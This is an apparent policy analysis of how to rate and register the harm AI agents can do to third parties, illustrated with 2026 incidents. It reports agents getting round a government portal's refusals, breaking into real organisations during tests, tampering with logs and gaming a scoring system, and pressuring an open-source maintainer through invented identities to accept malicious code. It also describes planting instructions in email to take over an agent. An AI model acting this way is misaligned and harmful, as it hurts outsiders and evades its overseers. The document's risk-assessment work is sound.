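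Marles also said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal and that it accessed only public information. One of those websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from that institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. The two accounts could both be true, since the failed attempt exposed no data, but few security officers would consider such an attempt normal.

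The event rates very low for OpenAI alone, because the agent came back with data and nothing suggests that it damaged any of the company's systems. Counting harm to all parties raises the rating to low. The effect on Services Australia was limited, as it lost control of some internal files and had to put several days of skilled work into the problem.

Much of the Prime Minister's attention to the event concerned the delay and what an agent might do next time, which weakens the case an assessor could make for rating it moderate because it occupied him. In November, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the direct implications were minor but the issue was serious because there might be worse consequences elsewhere, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

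Counting reputational damage would probably raise OpenAI's own rating to low and remove the difference between the two scopes. But that damage depended on OpenAI discovering the incident, which it did during a retrospective review of billions of runs, begun after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had never looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, the agency's files would have been just as exposed without any damage to OpenAI's reputation. A company that used reputational damage to measure outsiders' losses would therefore give the lowest ratings to the harms it was least likely to notice.

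### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own hacking tests on 23 July, in response to the news about OpenAI. That day it found signs that its model, Claude, might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

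In the tests, a model looked for secret information hidden on another machine. The models were given a fictional scenario, but the machines they attacked were real. The earliest incidents happened in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. At least one organisation therefore waited between 88 and 117 days for a warning, depending on the day in April, probably longer than Services Australia waited.

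Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic reached only two of the three when it sent its notices. Although it had the evidence and a reason to tell them, one victim could still have remained unaware of the intrusion.

The incident rates low when only harm to Anthropic is counted. Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the main effects on it were the review and the interruption to its testing. Counting harm to all parties raises the rating to moderate, because an intruder had compromised infrastructure at three organisations, and each needed to find out what the intruder had done.

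This is the least certain of the ratings. On NIST's scale, even a low impact on operations involves a noticeable loss of effectiveness, and two of the victims noticed nothing. A low rating would be fairer if their investigations showed that Claude had changed nothing and seen nothing private. But a victim's failure to notice is weak evidence that confidentiality was not harmed, because private information can be copied without its owner noticing.

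The test's isolation protected Anthropic but not third parties. An assessor who considered only what the agent could do to Anthropic would have found the test well isolated and the potential harm small.

### An open-source maintainer

In the fourth case, the deploying body was a government institute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing frontier models developed by Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber misuse filters switched off, took the other two.

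In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused.

The maintainer was therefore both the target of the attack and the safeguard against it, and caught it by reading the code, not through a warning from the institute. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the runs took place between 25 and 28 July, the attempts failed, and, to the institute's knowledge, no real-world harm resulted.

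The event rates low under both scopes. The institute had to review its runs and catalogue what the agents had done. The maintainer lost time and faced pressure from fictitious people, which is minor harm to an individual on NIST's scale.

The equal ratings hide a difference in how well each side can absorb the harm. The institute has staff whose job includes investigating agents. A maintainer may be a volunteer, and one who starts to suspect every new contributor could lose genuine ones. NIST's scale has no good way to record that loss, although a separate row for individuals would at least keep the institute's rating from obscuring it.

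Pinsent Masons reported that the institute is treating the event as "a serious security incident", although it knows of no harm. This description does not justify raising the rating to moderate, the level NIST defines as a "serious" effect, because the institute was describing what the agent tried to do and NIST's scale measures the harm to the victim.

### Known harm and plausible harm

Counting harm to third parties and the public raised only two of the four ratings, by one level each, when the ratings were based on known harm. Known harm is partly the wrong measure, because an impact level is supposed to reflect the worst harm a system could plausibly cause, and that did not happen in any of the four cases.

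A second pair of ratings can cover plausible harm. These ratings are more speculative than the first pair and are based on the assumption that the agent could reach everything it actually reached.

| Event | Known harm: deploying body | Known harm: all parties | Plausible harm: deploying body | Plausible harm: all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Moderate | Moderate | High | High or very high |
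| Medicare portal | Very low | Low | Low | High |
| Anthropic's tests | Low | Moderate | Low | High |
| Open-source maintainer | Low | Low | Low | High or very high |

The agents were in the production systems of Hugging Face, whose files many other organisations download. If an agent had tried to alter a popular model and succeeded, it might have harmed organisations that had never dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI's own plausible loss was also high, because an agent loose in its research infrastructure could destroy or expose work the company depends on. Counting harm to third parties therefore raises the rating by a level only if the assessor treats harm to OpenAI and harm to downstream organisations as two separate severe effects.

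The gap between the two ratings is much larger in the other three cases. The Medicare portal happened to hold no patient records. The agent chose it because it expected to find an answer there, and it had already tried another health body. If it had accidentally broken something on a server that a hospital relied on, the harm could have been severe, even with OpenAI's systems unaffected.

In Anthropic's tests, models following a fictional scenario attacked whichever machines they found, and one could have belonged to a clinic. If the maintainer had been tired or trusting, the malicious code could have reached everyone who installed the project's next version.

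An objection to these ratings is that worst cases are too easy to invent, and that any agent with internet access would rate high if the assessor imagined an unlucky enough victim. This is partly valid, because FIPS 199 covers only harm that could be expected, and nobody has shown that the Medicare agent could have broken into a hospital. An assessor who required evidence that the agent could reach such systems might rate its impact moderate, which would still be above the rating for OpenAI alone. The objection applies less to the maintainer's case, because the agent did attempt the attack and a person stopped it.

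### The same events against the legal thresholds

None of the four incidents comes near the numerical thresholds. If the Hugging Face attack cost its victims $20 million in total, a generous assumption, a single incident would have to cost 50 times as much to reach California's $1 billion threshold and 10,000 times as much to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, taken as $200 billion.

The events fit much more closely with California's conduct test, which covers unsupervised cyberattacks and agents that evade their developer's control. The intrusions at Hugging Face, at the Medicare portal and in Anthropic's tests all arguably meet it. The law's drafters seem to have foreseen this type of behaviour quite well, but the definition covers it only when the damage is enormous.

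California's lower threshold, for reporting a critical safety incident, also leaves out most of these events. With nobody injured and no catastrophe, the only remaining ground is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Here the details matter:

- At Hugging Face, the agents tried to trick the test's scoring system and to tamper with logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The test was meant to measure hacking and not to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests may not apply. A report would be due if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about that for a long time.
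- The Medicare agent got around the portal's refusals. That is a different thing from deceiving OpenAI.
- Anthropic's models were following a scenario that Anthropic had given them.
- Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer, who was a stranger and not its developer.

At most one of the four incidents would clearly raise the question of whether a report was required in California, and in that incident the developer was itself a victim. New York's law was not yet in force.

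Because none of these incidents caused a death, the EU's definition of a serious incident is also hard to meet. The Hugging Face attack or the three intrusions in Anthropic's tests might count as serious harm to property, if that includes compromised computers, or as a breach of fundamental rights, if the agents saw personal data. Neither is clear from the known facts. The Medicare and maintainer cases almost certainly don't meet the definition.

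Australia responded by looking at conduct rather than the size of the harm. On 10 November the government released the 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had led across several agencies. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, one recommendation is that the government consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, so that they have less reason to stay silent.

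The review also suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Albanese said the government had accepted every recommendation, as CNA reported in *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The government plans to legislate and have a new regulator enforce the rules. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the agencies assessed the harm.

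A reporting duty based on conduct would probably have covered the Medicare incident, which no threshold based on harm covers. Much depends on the drafting, and the government has yet to define an incident, a serious risk or a frontier AI company, or to say what "rapidly" means.

Even a strict reporting duty would have removed only a small part of the delay. If a 15-day deadline like California's had run from the day OpenAI is known to have documented the incident, the company would have had to tell the agency by 27 August, 14 days earlier than it did. The first 54 of the 83 days passed before that documentation, and no deadline that starts with discovery can shorten them. Closer monitoring might have shortened them, and one of the main uses of an impact level is deciding how closely to monitor a system. This is a better argument for rating harm to outsiders in advance than the modest change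 in the known-harm ratings.

### Hindsight and missing cases

An intrusion is easy to rate once everyone knows where the agent went. An assessor in early June would have had to imagine a research agent breaking into a government website to get a statistic, and many sensible people would have thought that far-fetched. Hindsight also makes both events look milder than they might have looked to someone watching them happen, because no patient records leaked and the maintainer said no.

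By July, OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised. According to Axios, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The company did not yet know about Medicare, but it knew enough to ask what an escaped agent might do to other people.

Four events are also too few to support a rate, and they are not a random sample. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic found its three incidents, because the Hugging Face attack had prompted both companies to search their records. Developers that have not searched cannot disclose incidents they don't know about. Those missing cases could be mostly trivial, or they could include worse ones whose victims, like two of Anthropic's, never noticed. Most of the evidence on harm also comes from the organisations that ran the agents, and the reliability of a review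 that found no evidence of something depends on how good the logs were.

The ratings also assume that someone would have rated the tests at all. The two companies and the British institute don't have to use FIPS 199 or SP 800-30, and OpenAI's own framework rates models, not individual test runs. A team that sees a test as a way to measure danger may not think of it as a deployment that needs its own impact level. If no level is assigned, it makes no difference whether harm to third parties would have counted.

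If a team had rated its tests, counting harm to third parties would have changed the ratings only for an assessor who considered that the test environment's isolation might fail. An assessor who took the isolation for granted would have concluded that the agent could not reach outsiders, so harm to them would be negligible and the rating would be low whether or not they were counted.

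## How affected third parties can be identified

Before rating the harm an agent could do to third parties, an assessor has to identify them. The assessor can list them in a register with one row for each party. Each row gives how harm could reach that party, the worst plausible effect and a contact point.

The parties fall into three groups:

- Named parties are people and organisations that the deploying body can identify in advance, such as a supplier.
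- Classes are groups that it can describe but not list, such as everyone who has installed a certain program.
- The public at large includes people in other countries. It belongs in the register when harm could reach almost anyone.

The groups differ mainly in how a warning could reach them. A company can phone a supplier, but it usually needs a go-between, such as a trade association, to reach a class, and a regulator or the press to reach the public. Assessors should therefore name parties wherever they can. Most companies can name their customers individually instead of listing them as a class, because their billing systems contain customers' names and phone numbers.

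An assessor can start looking for affected third parties from what the agent can access, from a possible harm, or from past incidents. For example, a British logistics firm that delivers chilled food and medicines for 250 customers might give an agent access to the internet, email and the code repository where its programmers store their software. The agent would rearrange deliveries when a road closes and fix faults in the firm's tracking software.

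### Tracing outward from access

For this method the assessor needs the agent's permission settings, the firm's contracts and someone who knows how its systems connect. The steps are:

1. List everything the agent can read, change, send or buy, whether or not its job requires it.
2. For each item, ask who owns it, whom it describes and who depends on it.
3. Ask who depends on those parties in turn, until a stopping rule applies.
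4. Assume that one control fails, and add whoever the agent could then reach.

The firm's agent can read the dispatchers' email and send messages in their name. The messages describe customers, subcontracted drivers and people who get deliveries at home. Customers also depend on the messages, because a warehouse will hand over goods to whichever driver the firm's email names.

The agent can change the tracking software in the repository. Forty customers run this software on their own computers, and it updates automatically. The firm also publishes part of its code, a route-planning library that anyone can download and build into their own software.

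Internet access makes the first step harder, since the agent can reach every public website. It is sensible to name the sites the agent will use for its job and treat the rest as a class. This agent will use government road and customs portals, and an online freight exchange where it can hire lorries. Small hauliers depend on the exchange for work, and other firms depend on it for lorries.

Three more parties could be affected if a control fails. An old file in the repository contains passwords for three customers' warehouse systems. The agent isn't meant to use them, but it may get around a restriction, as OpenAI's research agent did when the Medicare portal blocked it and it found another way in. All three warehouses therefore go in the register.

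This method mostly identifies parties by name, often with contact details from the contracts. It shows little about how badly each could be harmed, and it tends to miss people several steps removed from the firm. For example, the firm knows that a pharmacy depends on its deliveries, but it has no dealings with the pharmacy's patients.

### Tracing back from harm

The assessor can instead begin with a threat scenario and the people it would hurt:

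1. Choose a scenario, such as a criminal taking control of the agent by planting instructions in an email.
2. Describe the worst loss that could plausibly follow, and name who would suffer it.
3. Work backwards from the loss, one event at a time, until the chain reaches something the agent can do.
4. Add everyone who would suffer at any point in the chain, or discard the chain if one of its links is impossible.

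For the logistics firm, the loss might be the death of a patient who could not get insulin. The pharmacy ran out because a warehouse gave its delivery to a thief, and the warehouse did that because the agent's email named the thief as the driver. This chain adds patients to the list of affected third parties. It also shows that the firm's six pharmacy customers need a separate row from its restaurants, which can manage a day without fresh fish.

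The method depends on people who know the customers' businesses, such as a pharmacist who can say how many days' stock a pharmacy keeps. It identifies the worst effects and the people affected, though mostly as classes rather than individuals. It misses the victims of scenarios nobody thought of.

A checklist of harms makes such gaps less likely. Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Map*, list 36 harms that can follow when someone attacks or misuses AI. They sort them by victim: 12 for people and organisations that use an AI system, 13 for those that don't, nine for society and two for the system's provider. The 13 harms to non-users are the most useful here:

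- Privacy: AI leaks personal information, identifies people from scattered fragments, infers their character from their faces, or produces emails and voices that trick them into giving up secrets.
- Hostile use: people use AI for cyberattacks, military purposes or disinformation.
- Rights and choices: AI copies creative work, manipulates decisions, or produces unethical output or actions.
- Direct harm: people suffer physically, psychologically or financially.

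An assessor can go through this list for each of the agent's tools. For example, identifying people from fragments of information could harm anyone who gets medicines delivered at home. A stranger with the firm's delivery records could combine an address with the name of a specialist pharmacy and guess the recipient's illness.

Some of these harms follow directly from a failure, as when a leak exposes someone's details, while others take several steps. In one example from Kato and colleagues, an attacker takes control of a model and uses it to produce disinformation, which then influences people who have never used the model. They also observe that misuse may do no harm until the criminal achieves their aim. The warehouse loses nothing until the thief's lorry arrives, so the firm may have a few hours to prevent the loss with a phone call. This is a good reason to record the whole path in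 the register, not just its start and end.

Kato and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are broad, that the map doesn't show how severe each harm is, and that it doesn't yet cover agents. The groups are so broad that a hospital and a foreign ministry both count as non-users. The map also has no entry for shortages, so an assessor could miss a hospital that ran out of medicine.

GPT-4.1 was also given the list, along with a news article about AI-assisted hacking. It picked out two outside concerns: cyberattacks, and the principle that AI should benefit people, which is less obvious in a story about hacking. One article is weak evidence that this works. The model was also instructed to leave out harms that had not happened yet, and a firm building a register would have to reverse that instruction.

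### Learning from records

Past incidents help when an assessor lacks the imagination, or the authority, to put an unlikely victim in the register. The method has three steps:

1. Search incident databases and company disclosures for systems with the same tools, even if they belong to a different industry.
2. Note who suffered in each incident. If the database has a field for harmed parties, start there, but read the underlying report too, because a label such as "the public" is too vague for a register.
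3. Ask who would be in the same position in the new deployment.

For the logistics firm, the Medicare incident suggests that the owners of the road and customs portals could be affected. The attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to push malicious code into an open-source project suggests the same of the volunteers who maintain the free software that the firm's own programs use. An agent trying to fix a fault quickly has a reason to press a maintainer to accept a bad change. The firm's managers might have thought this far-fetched before 2026, but they can now cite a case in the register.

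Records can be used to identify the types of victim and to provide evidence that harm can actually reach them. They leave out victims who never found out they were affected, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests could easily have been among these.

Incident databases also miss people whom journalists overlook. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) points out that the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, takes many of its sources from newspapers. The paper examines 12,385 articles on AI's negative effects from news outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering misuse by malicious actors, which includes cyberattacks, ranged from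 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

Some of these differences may reflect what happened in each country. But if editors' interests explain part of them, a harm is more likely to enter a database if it happens in one country than in another. The study probably understates the problem, because Allaham and colleagues looked only at articles in English and could collect the text of only 17.5% of those they selected. A small firm in Peru that lost its website to an agent could easily be missing from every source. An assessor should therefore use records only to add parties to the register, never to remove them.

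### HUDERIA, ISO/IEC 42005 and Article 27

Three published procedures for assessing AI systems also include a step for identifying the people affected.

HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and is voluntary for governments and companies alike. In the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the steps that help to identify people are:

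1. Preliminary scoping: the team describes the system's purpose and setting, and lists the people and groups it might affect, including anything that makes them vulnerable.
2. Mapping: after studying the risk factors, the team describes the possible harm to each group. It estimates how serious the harm is, how many people it reaches and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is.
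3. Triage: the team decides whether the risks justify more work.
4. Stakeholder analysis: the team looks again for people who face disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable or have little influence over the system.
5. Positionality reflection: team members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, and whose viewpoint is missing.

The later steps of the stakeholder process are about seeking these people's views.

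All three tracing methods depend on who does the tracing, and positionality reflection addresses this weakness. A team of office workers who can drive to another pharmacy may not think of a housebound patient who can't. HUDERIA's idea of exposure, the share of a group that a system harms, also helps. Most customers will never notice if a false email diverts 2% of the firm's deliveries. But if one of those deliveries was for all of a pharmacy's housebound patients, that group's exposure is close to 100%, so it needs its own row.

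HUDERIA also has gaps. The Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed questions for choosing stakeholders when it published the April 2026 edition, and teams may skip the stakeholder process. Because the method focuses on rights and public institutions, an assessor could also leave out a haulier that goes bankrupt.

ISO/IEC 42005 is a voluntary international standard on how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an interested party very broadly, as anyone whom a decision or activity can affect or who believes that it affects them. The port that had never heard of the haulage firm would count, although it had no "vested interest" in the firm under NIST's wording. The published standard has separate headings for directly affected parties and other relevant parties,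 which prompts an assessor to look beyond the people the system deals with.

The draft standard is much narrower on misuse, defining reasonably foreseeable misuse as the result of predictable behaviour by intended users. A dispatcher who lets the agent send emails unchecked is an intended user, but a thief who plants instructions in an email is not. It also has a heading for system failures, which could cover the agent's own mistakes, but the thief doesn't fit well there either. An assessor who followed these definitions strictly could miss that the warehouse, the pharmacy and the patient are affected.

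A company could also satisfy the wide definition without learning much about the people its system affects. URM Consulting, which advises companies on such standards, lists the possible interested parties as providers, producers, customers, partners, auditors, "AI subjects", authorities and professional bodies. Only AI subjects are on the list simply because the system affects them. A company could describe its partners and auditors in detail and everyone else in one line.

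Unlike the other two, Article 27 of the EU AI Act is law. It requires certain deploying bodies to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must describe how, when and how often they will use the system. They must then identify which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect "in the specific context" where they use it, and the specific risks of harm to them. The reference to context is helpful because it rules out copying a generic list from the developer.

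The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of public services. A hospital group could therefore have to do an assessment, but only if its AI system counts as high-risk. The logistics firm probably would not have to. The duty does not apply to developers simply because they make general-purpose models.

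Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* explains that there is also an exception for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water, gas, electricity and digital networks. Other parts of the Act deal with the safety of those systems. But the exception is unfortunate for identifying affected people, because a failure in the water supply could harm more outsiders than almost anything on the list.

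The wording of Article 27 of the EU AI Act leaves out some affected third parties. It refers to "natural persons", which excludes companies and foreign governments. Because it covers only those "likely" to be affected, it also leaves out the victims of rare catastrophes, whom impact categorisation is supposed to count. Deployers also describe the system's use "in line with its intended purpose", so they could overlook an agent that uses its permissions for something else.

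Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for this kind of high-risk system will not start until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendments that delayed them also made "greater allowances" for these assessments. The final duty may therefore be lighter than the one in the original text.

### The logistics firm's register

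Put together, the firm's findings look like this:

| Party | Group | Path of harm | Worst plausible effect | Contact point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three customers with warehouse systems | Named | Agent uses the passwords in the old file | Warehouses stop work for days | Each customer's security team |
| 40 customers that run the tracking software | Named | A bad change reaches them all in an automatic update | All 40 lose track of their stock at once | Technical contact in each contract |
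| Six pharmacies | Named | A false email sends medicines to a thief | They run out of essential medicines | Duty pharmacist |
| The pharmacies' patients | Class | Their pharmacy runs out | Death | The pharmacies |
| People who get deliveries at home | Named | Agent sends delivery records to a stranger | Someone finds a person in hiding, or exposes an illness | Phone number in the delivery record |
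| Small hauliers | Named once hired | Agent books lorries and then cancels them repeatedly | Bankruptcy | The freight exchange |
| Other firms that need lorries | Class | Agent books every lorry in the region after a road closes | A hospital's supplies arrive late | The freight exchange, trade association |
| Volunteers who maintain free software | Named | Agent presses them to accept a bad change | They approve code that lets attackers into many systems | Each project's security address |
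| Users of the route-planning library | Class | Agent adds a back door to the library | Attackers disable an ambulance service that uses it | Notice on the download page, national cyber agency |
| Owners of road and customs portals | Named | Agent overloads a portal or breaks into it | Goods cannot clear customs at a port | Each agency's incident desk |
| The public, in Britain and abroad | Public | A failure in the library or the customs system spreads to essential services | Deaths in several countries | Cyber agencies in the countries affected |

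The effects are illustrative, and another assessor might find some of the causal chains too long to be plausible. Most of these events would hurt the firm, but mainly through the loss of customers and several days' work, which it might rate as moderate on NIST's scale. The harm to patients is enough to raise the agent's impact level to high.

It also suggests that, as a safeguard, the firm could require a dispatcher to confirm any change of driver by phone before a warehouse releases medicines. This would keep an unconfirmed change from affecting patients with little extra effort, and the agent could still rearrange restaurant deliveries without a call. The row for lorries suggests a different measure, such as a limit on how many the agent can book in an hour.

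The contact points need as much care as the other columns, since warnings were slow to reach victims in both the Medicare and Anthropic cases. The firm should test each address in advance and find a second one for each of the parties it could hurt most. If each pharmacy agrees to pass on a warning, the firm doesn't need the patients' names, which the pharmacies should not give it anyway.

The row for the public is the easiest to write badly. If it says only "harm to society", without saying how the harm would happen, the firm can't tell what to prevent or whom to call. If the row traces the harm through the library and the customs system, the firm can work out both. It can also see which foreign agencies to add, namely those in countries where many people download the library or where the firm's lorries cross the border.

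### Parties that stay hidden

The library's users can be hard to identify because many use it only through other software. Suppose that 30 software makers build it into products that have 500 customers each. The library then has 30 × 500 = 15,000 indirect users, few of whom will have heard of it or of the logistics firm. The firm can count downloads but usually can't see what people do with the code afterwards. Some buyers ask software makers for a list of components, which helps them discover that they depend on the library but doesn't help the firm identify them. The register can therefore list these users only as a class.

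New capabilities can increase the number of third parties an agent can affect, even if its permissions stay the same. If the developer replaces the agent's model with one that is better at finding security holes, the agent may be able to enter systems that it could previously only view. The logistics firm would see the same three tools and might conclude that nothing had changed.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation handle the risk tasks for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. On that principle, the deploying body should trace who could be affected through the system's access, because it sets the permissions. The developer should tell its customers when a new version could reach more people. Neither is well placed to find the patients, so the firm would have to ask the pharmacies.

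Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers have no list of deployments, so they can't trace outward from access, but they can still trace back from harm. A developer whose model is good at writing phishing emails can list bank customers and payroll staff as affected classes, and national cyber agencies as contact points. But it could name few parties beyond its own suppliers, and it could not tell a harmless deployment from a dangerous one. The organisations that download the model would have to write the detailed registers, and nobody can check whether they have done so.

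### When to stop listing

If every party has 20 others that depend on it, the third step out from a single customer reaches 20³ = 8,000 parties. Nobody would read or update a register that long, so the assessor needs rules for when to stop searching.

Merging rows is the easiest way to save space. Parties can share a row if they have the same path of harm, worst effect and type of contact point. The 40 customers with the tracking software need only one row, with their contact details in an attached list. The pharmacies need a separate row because their worst effect is different.

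The assessor can stop following a chain when the next party would suffer only a limited effect or could easily find a substitute. A restaurant can buy fish elsewhere, so its diners don't need a row. Before dropping a large class for this reason, the assessor should multiply the loss per person by the number of people in the class. A £200 repair is a small loss for each of the library's 15,000 indirect users, but the repairs would total £3 million.

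HUDERIA's triage has a similar rule, but a team can end the assessment if the harms are insignificant or unlikely. Likelihood is the wrong test for impact categorisation, and a team that used it would probably leave out the patients first.

Under the high-water mark, the overall level is the highest level in any row, so an assessor who needs only the overall level can stop adding rows once one reaches the top of the scale. This saves less work than it seems to, because the deploying body still needs the other rows to choose safeguards and to know whom to warn.

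Two assessors can also estimate how many parties they have missed. They work separately and then compare their lists. If one finds a parties, the other finds b, and m parties are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

Suppose the assessors make two lists of affected parties, one with 24 and the other with 18, and 12 parties are on both. They can estimate the total with the formula biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, which gives 24 × 18 / 12 = 36. Together the lists contain 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 parties, so about six are probably missing and the assessors should keep looking.

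The formula works well only if the lists are independent and every party is equally easy to find. Colleagues from the same office tend to think of the same obvious parties, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. It would be better for an outsider to write one of the lists. Even then, the estimate can't include parties that neither assessor had any chance of finding, such as the library's indirect users.

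Whatever stopping rule the assessor uses, the register should show the date, where each chain ended and why. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the system, its users, its setting or its interested parties change. The assessor should also reopen the register after any event that prompts a new rating of the agent, such as a wider permission, and when there is a new version of the model or a new customer whose patients, passengers or residents would depend on the agent.

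## How affected third parties can be consulted

Once an organization deploying an AI system has a register of the parties it could harm, it can consult them before it decides and notify them when something goes wrong. It can also inform them of its plans without needing an answer, or ask for their consent and go ahead only if they agree.

The logistics firm from the last section would inform its pharmacies by sending them a leaflet about its new agent. Before it sets the agent's impact level, it would consult them by asking how many days' stock they hold. It needs a warehouse's consent before the agent logs in to the warehouse's computers, and it notifies a pharmacy when a false email has diverted the pharmacy's medicines to a thief.

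Companies can easily pass off informing people as consulting them by adding a feedback form. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would have done if everyone had given the opposite answer.

| | Named parties | Classes | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | By letter, email or phone | Through a go-between, or a notice where members will see it | Through a website or the press |
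| Consultation | Ask each party | Ask a sample or a representative | Ask a random panel, a survey sample or a stand-in |
| Consent | Possible | Only if each member can opt out | Only indirectly, through elected governments |
| Notification | Directly, with an acknowledgement | Through a go-between, so some members will miss it | Through a regulator, the emergency services or the press |

Requiring consent gives every party a veto, even though it sounds like the fairest of the four methods. If each of the firm's 40 software customers independently had a 98% chance of agreeing to the agent, all 40 would agree with a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. For the 15,000 indirect users of its route-planning library, the probability would be practically zero. Consent suits the few cases where the agent would enter or change something that belongs to one party. The firm should either get permission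 to use the three warehouse passwords in its old file or delete them. A warehouse also can't consent on behalf of a pharmacy's patients.

### Consultation duties in data protection, AI and chemical safety

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many AI deployments. Under its Article 35, *Data protection impact assessment*, an organisation must assess the impact before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(9) requires it, "where appropriate", to seek the views of data subjects (the people the data describes) or their representatives, "without prejudice to the protection of commercial or public interests" or to security.

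Article 35 of the GDPR rightly calls for consultation before data processing begins, and allowing representatives makes the duty workable for large groups. But the organisation decides when consultation is appropriate, and Article 35 doesn't require it to publish the views it receives or explain what it did with them. The exceptions for commercial interests, public interests and security are probably narrower than they look. For example, a company can still consult people while leaving trade secrets out of its questions.

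The larger problem for impact categorisation is that some affected third parties are not data subjects. The logistics firm holds the addresses of people who get deliveries at home, so it might have to ask for their views. It holds no data on patients who collect their insulin from the pharmacy, although they face the worst harm, and a warehouse company is not a data subject. Article 35 tells organisations to consider the rights of "other persons concerned" when they choose safeguards, but paragraph 9 does not require organisations to consult them.

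The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Measure 3.1 of the chapter has developers gather information about each systemic risk from sources other than the model itself. The last of the eight methods it lists is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods". Developers might use these to investigate how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

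The Code's list of ways to gather information begins with "such as" and joins its items with "and/or", so a developer could rely on web searches and literature reviews and never speak to a member of the public. If it does ask people, their answers can affect the rating, because developers who sign the Code must use the information they gather when they design their tests, model the risk and estimate how severe the harm would be. The GDPR, by contrast, sometimes requires an organisation to ask people but doesn't settle what it must do with their answers.

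The Code also gives "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" as an example of monitoring after release. Developers must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. A developer could comply by stating that outsiders have no influence, which would still help a hospital decide whether responding to a consultation was worth its time.

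The strongest of the three models is the European Union's Seveso III Directive (*Directive 2012/18/EU*, 2012), named after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976. It covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, and requires governments to keep basic safety information about each site permanently available and up to date, including online. A separate EU reporting form for governments includes a question on whether, in the last five years, the public has also been actively given information on safety measures and on what to do in an accident.

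Consultation is a separate duty. It applies to new sites, to significant modifications, and to developments nearby that could make an accident more likely or more harmful. Under the European Union's *Article 15 Public consultation and participation in decision-making*, it works like this:

1. The public authority announces the project early, with a timetable and the decisions it might make.
2. It gives the people concerned the main reports and advice it has received.
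3. They send it their comments before it decides.
4. It takes the results into account.
5. It publishes the decision, the reasons, the results of the consultation and an explanation of how it used them.

Members of the public can seek a review under European Union rules. The UK government's *(Hazardous Substances) Regulations 2015* (2015) say that people must be able to comment on plans and programmes "when all options are open". An AI developer that asked for views after announcing a launch date would not meet that requirement.

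A chemical plant's neighbours are easy to find because they live near it, whereas an AI agent's neighbours are the people and organisations that depend on the same software or supplies. With neighbours defined this way, Seveso's Article 9 ("Domino effects") transfers well to AI. It makes neighbouring sites share information where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. The 40 companies that run the logistics firm's tracking software are neighbours in this sense. If one of them discovers a bad change, the other 39 need to hear within minutes, so the firm should put their security teams in touch with each other in advance.

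The rule on modifications also fits AI well, since giving an agent a new tool or a more capable model changes it about as much as adding a storage tank changes a plant. But a chemical plant takes years to build, while developers release frontier models every few months and could not run the whole Seveso procedure each time.

### Early access for defenders

Developers of frontier AI come closest to consulting outsiders when they give a model early to the organisations that would have to defend against it. In April 2026, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. These organisations used the model to search their own software for weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

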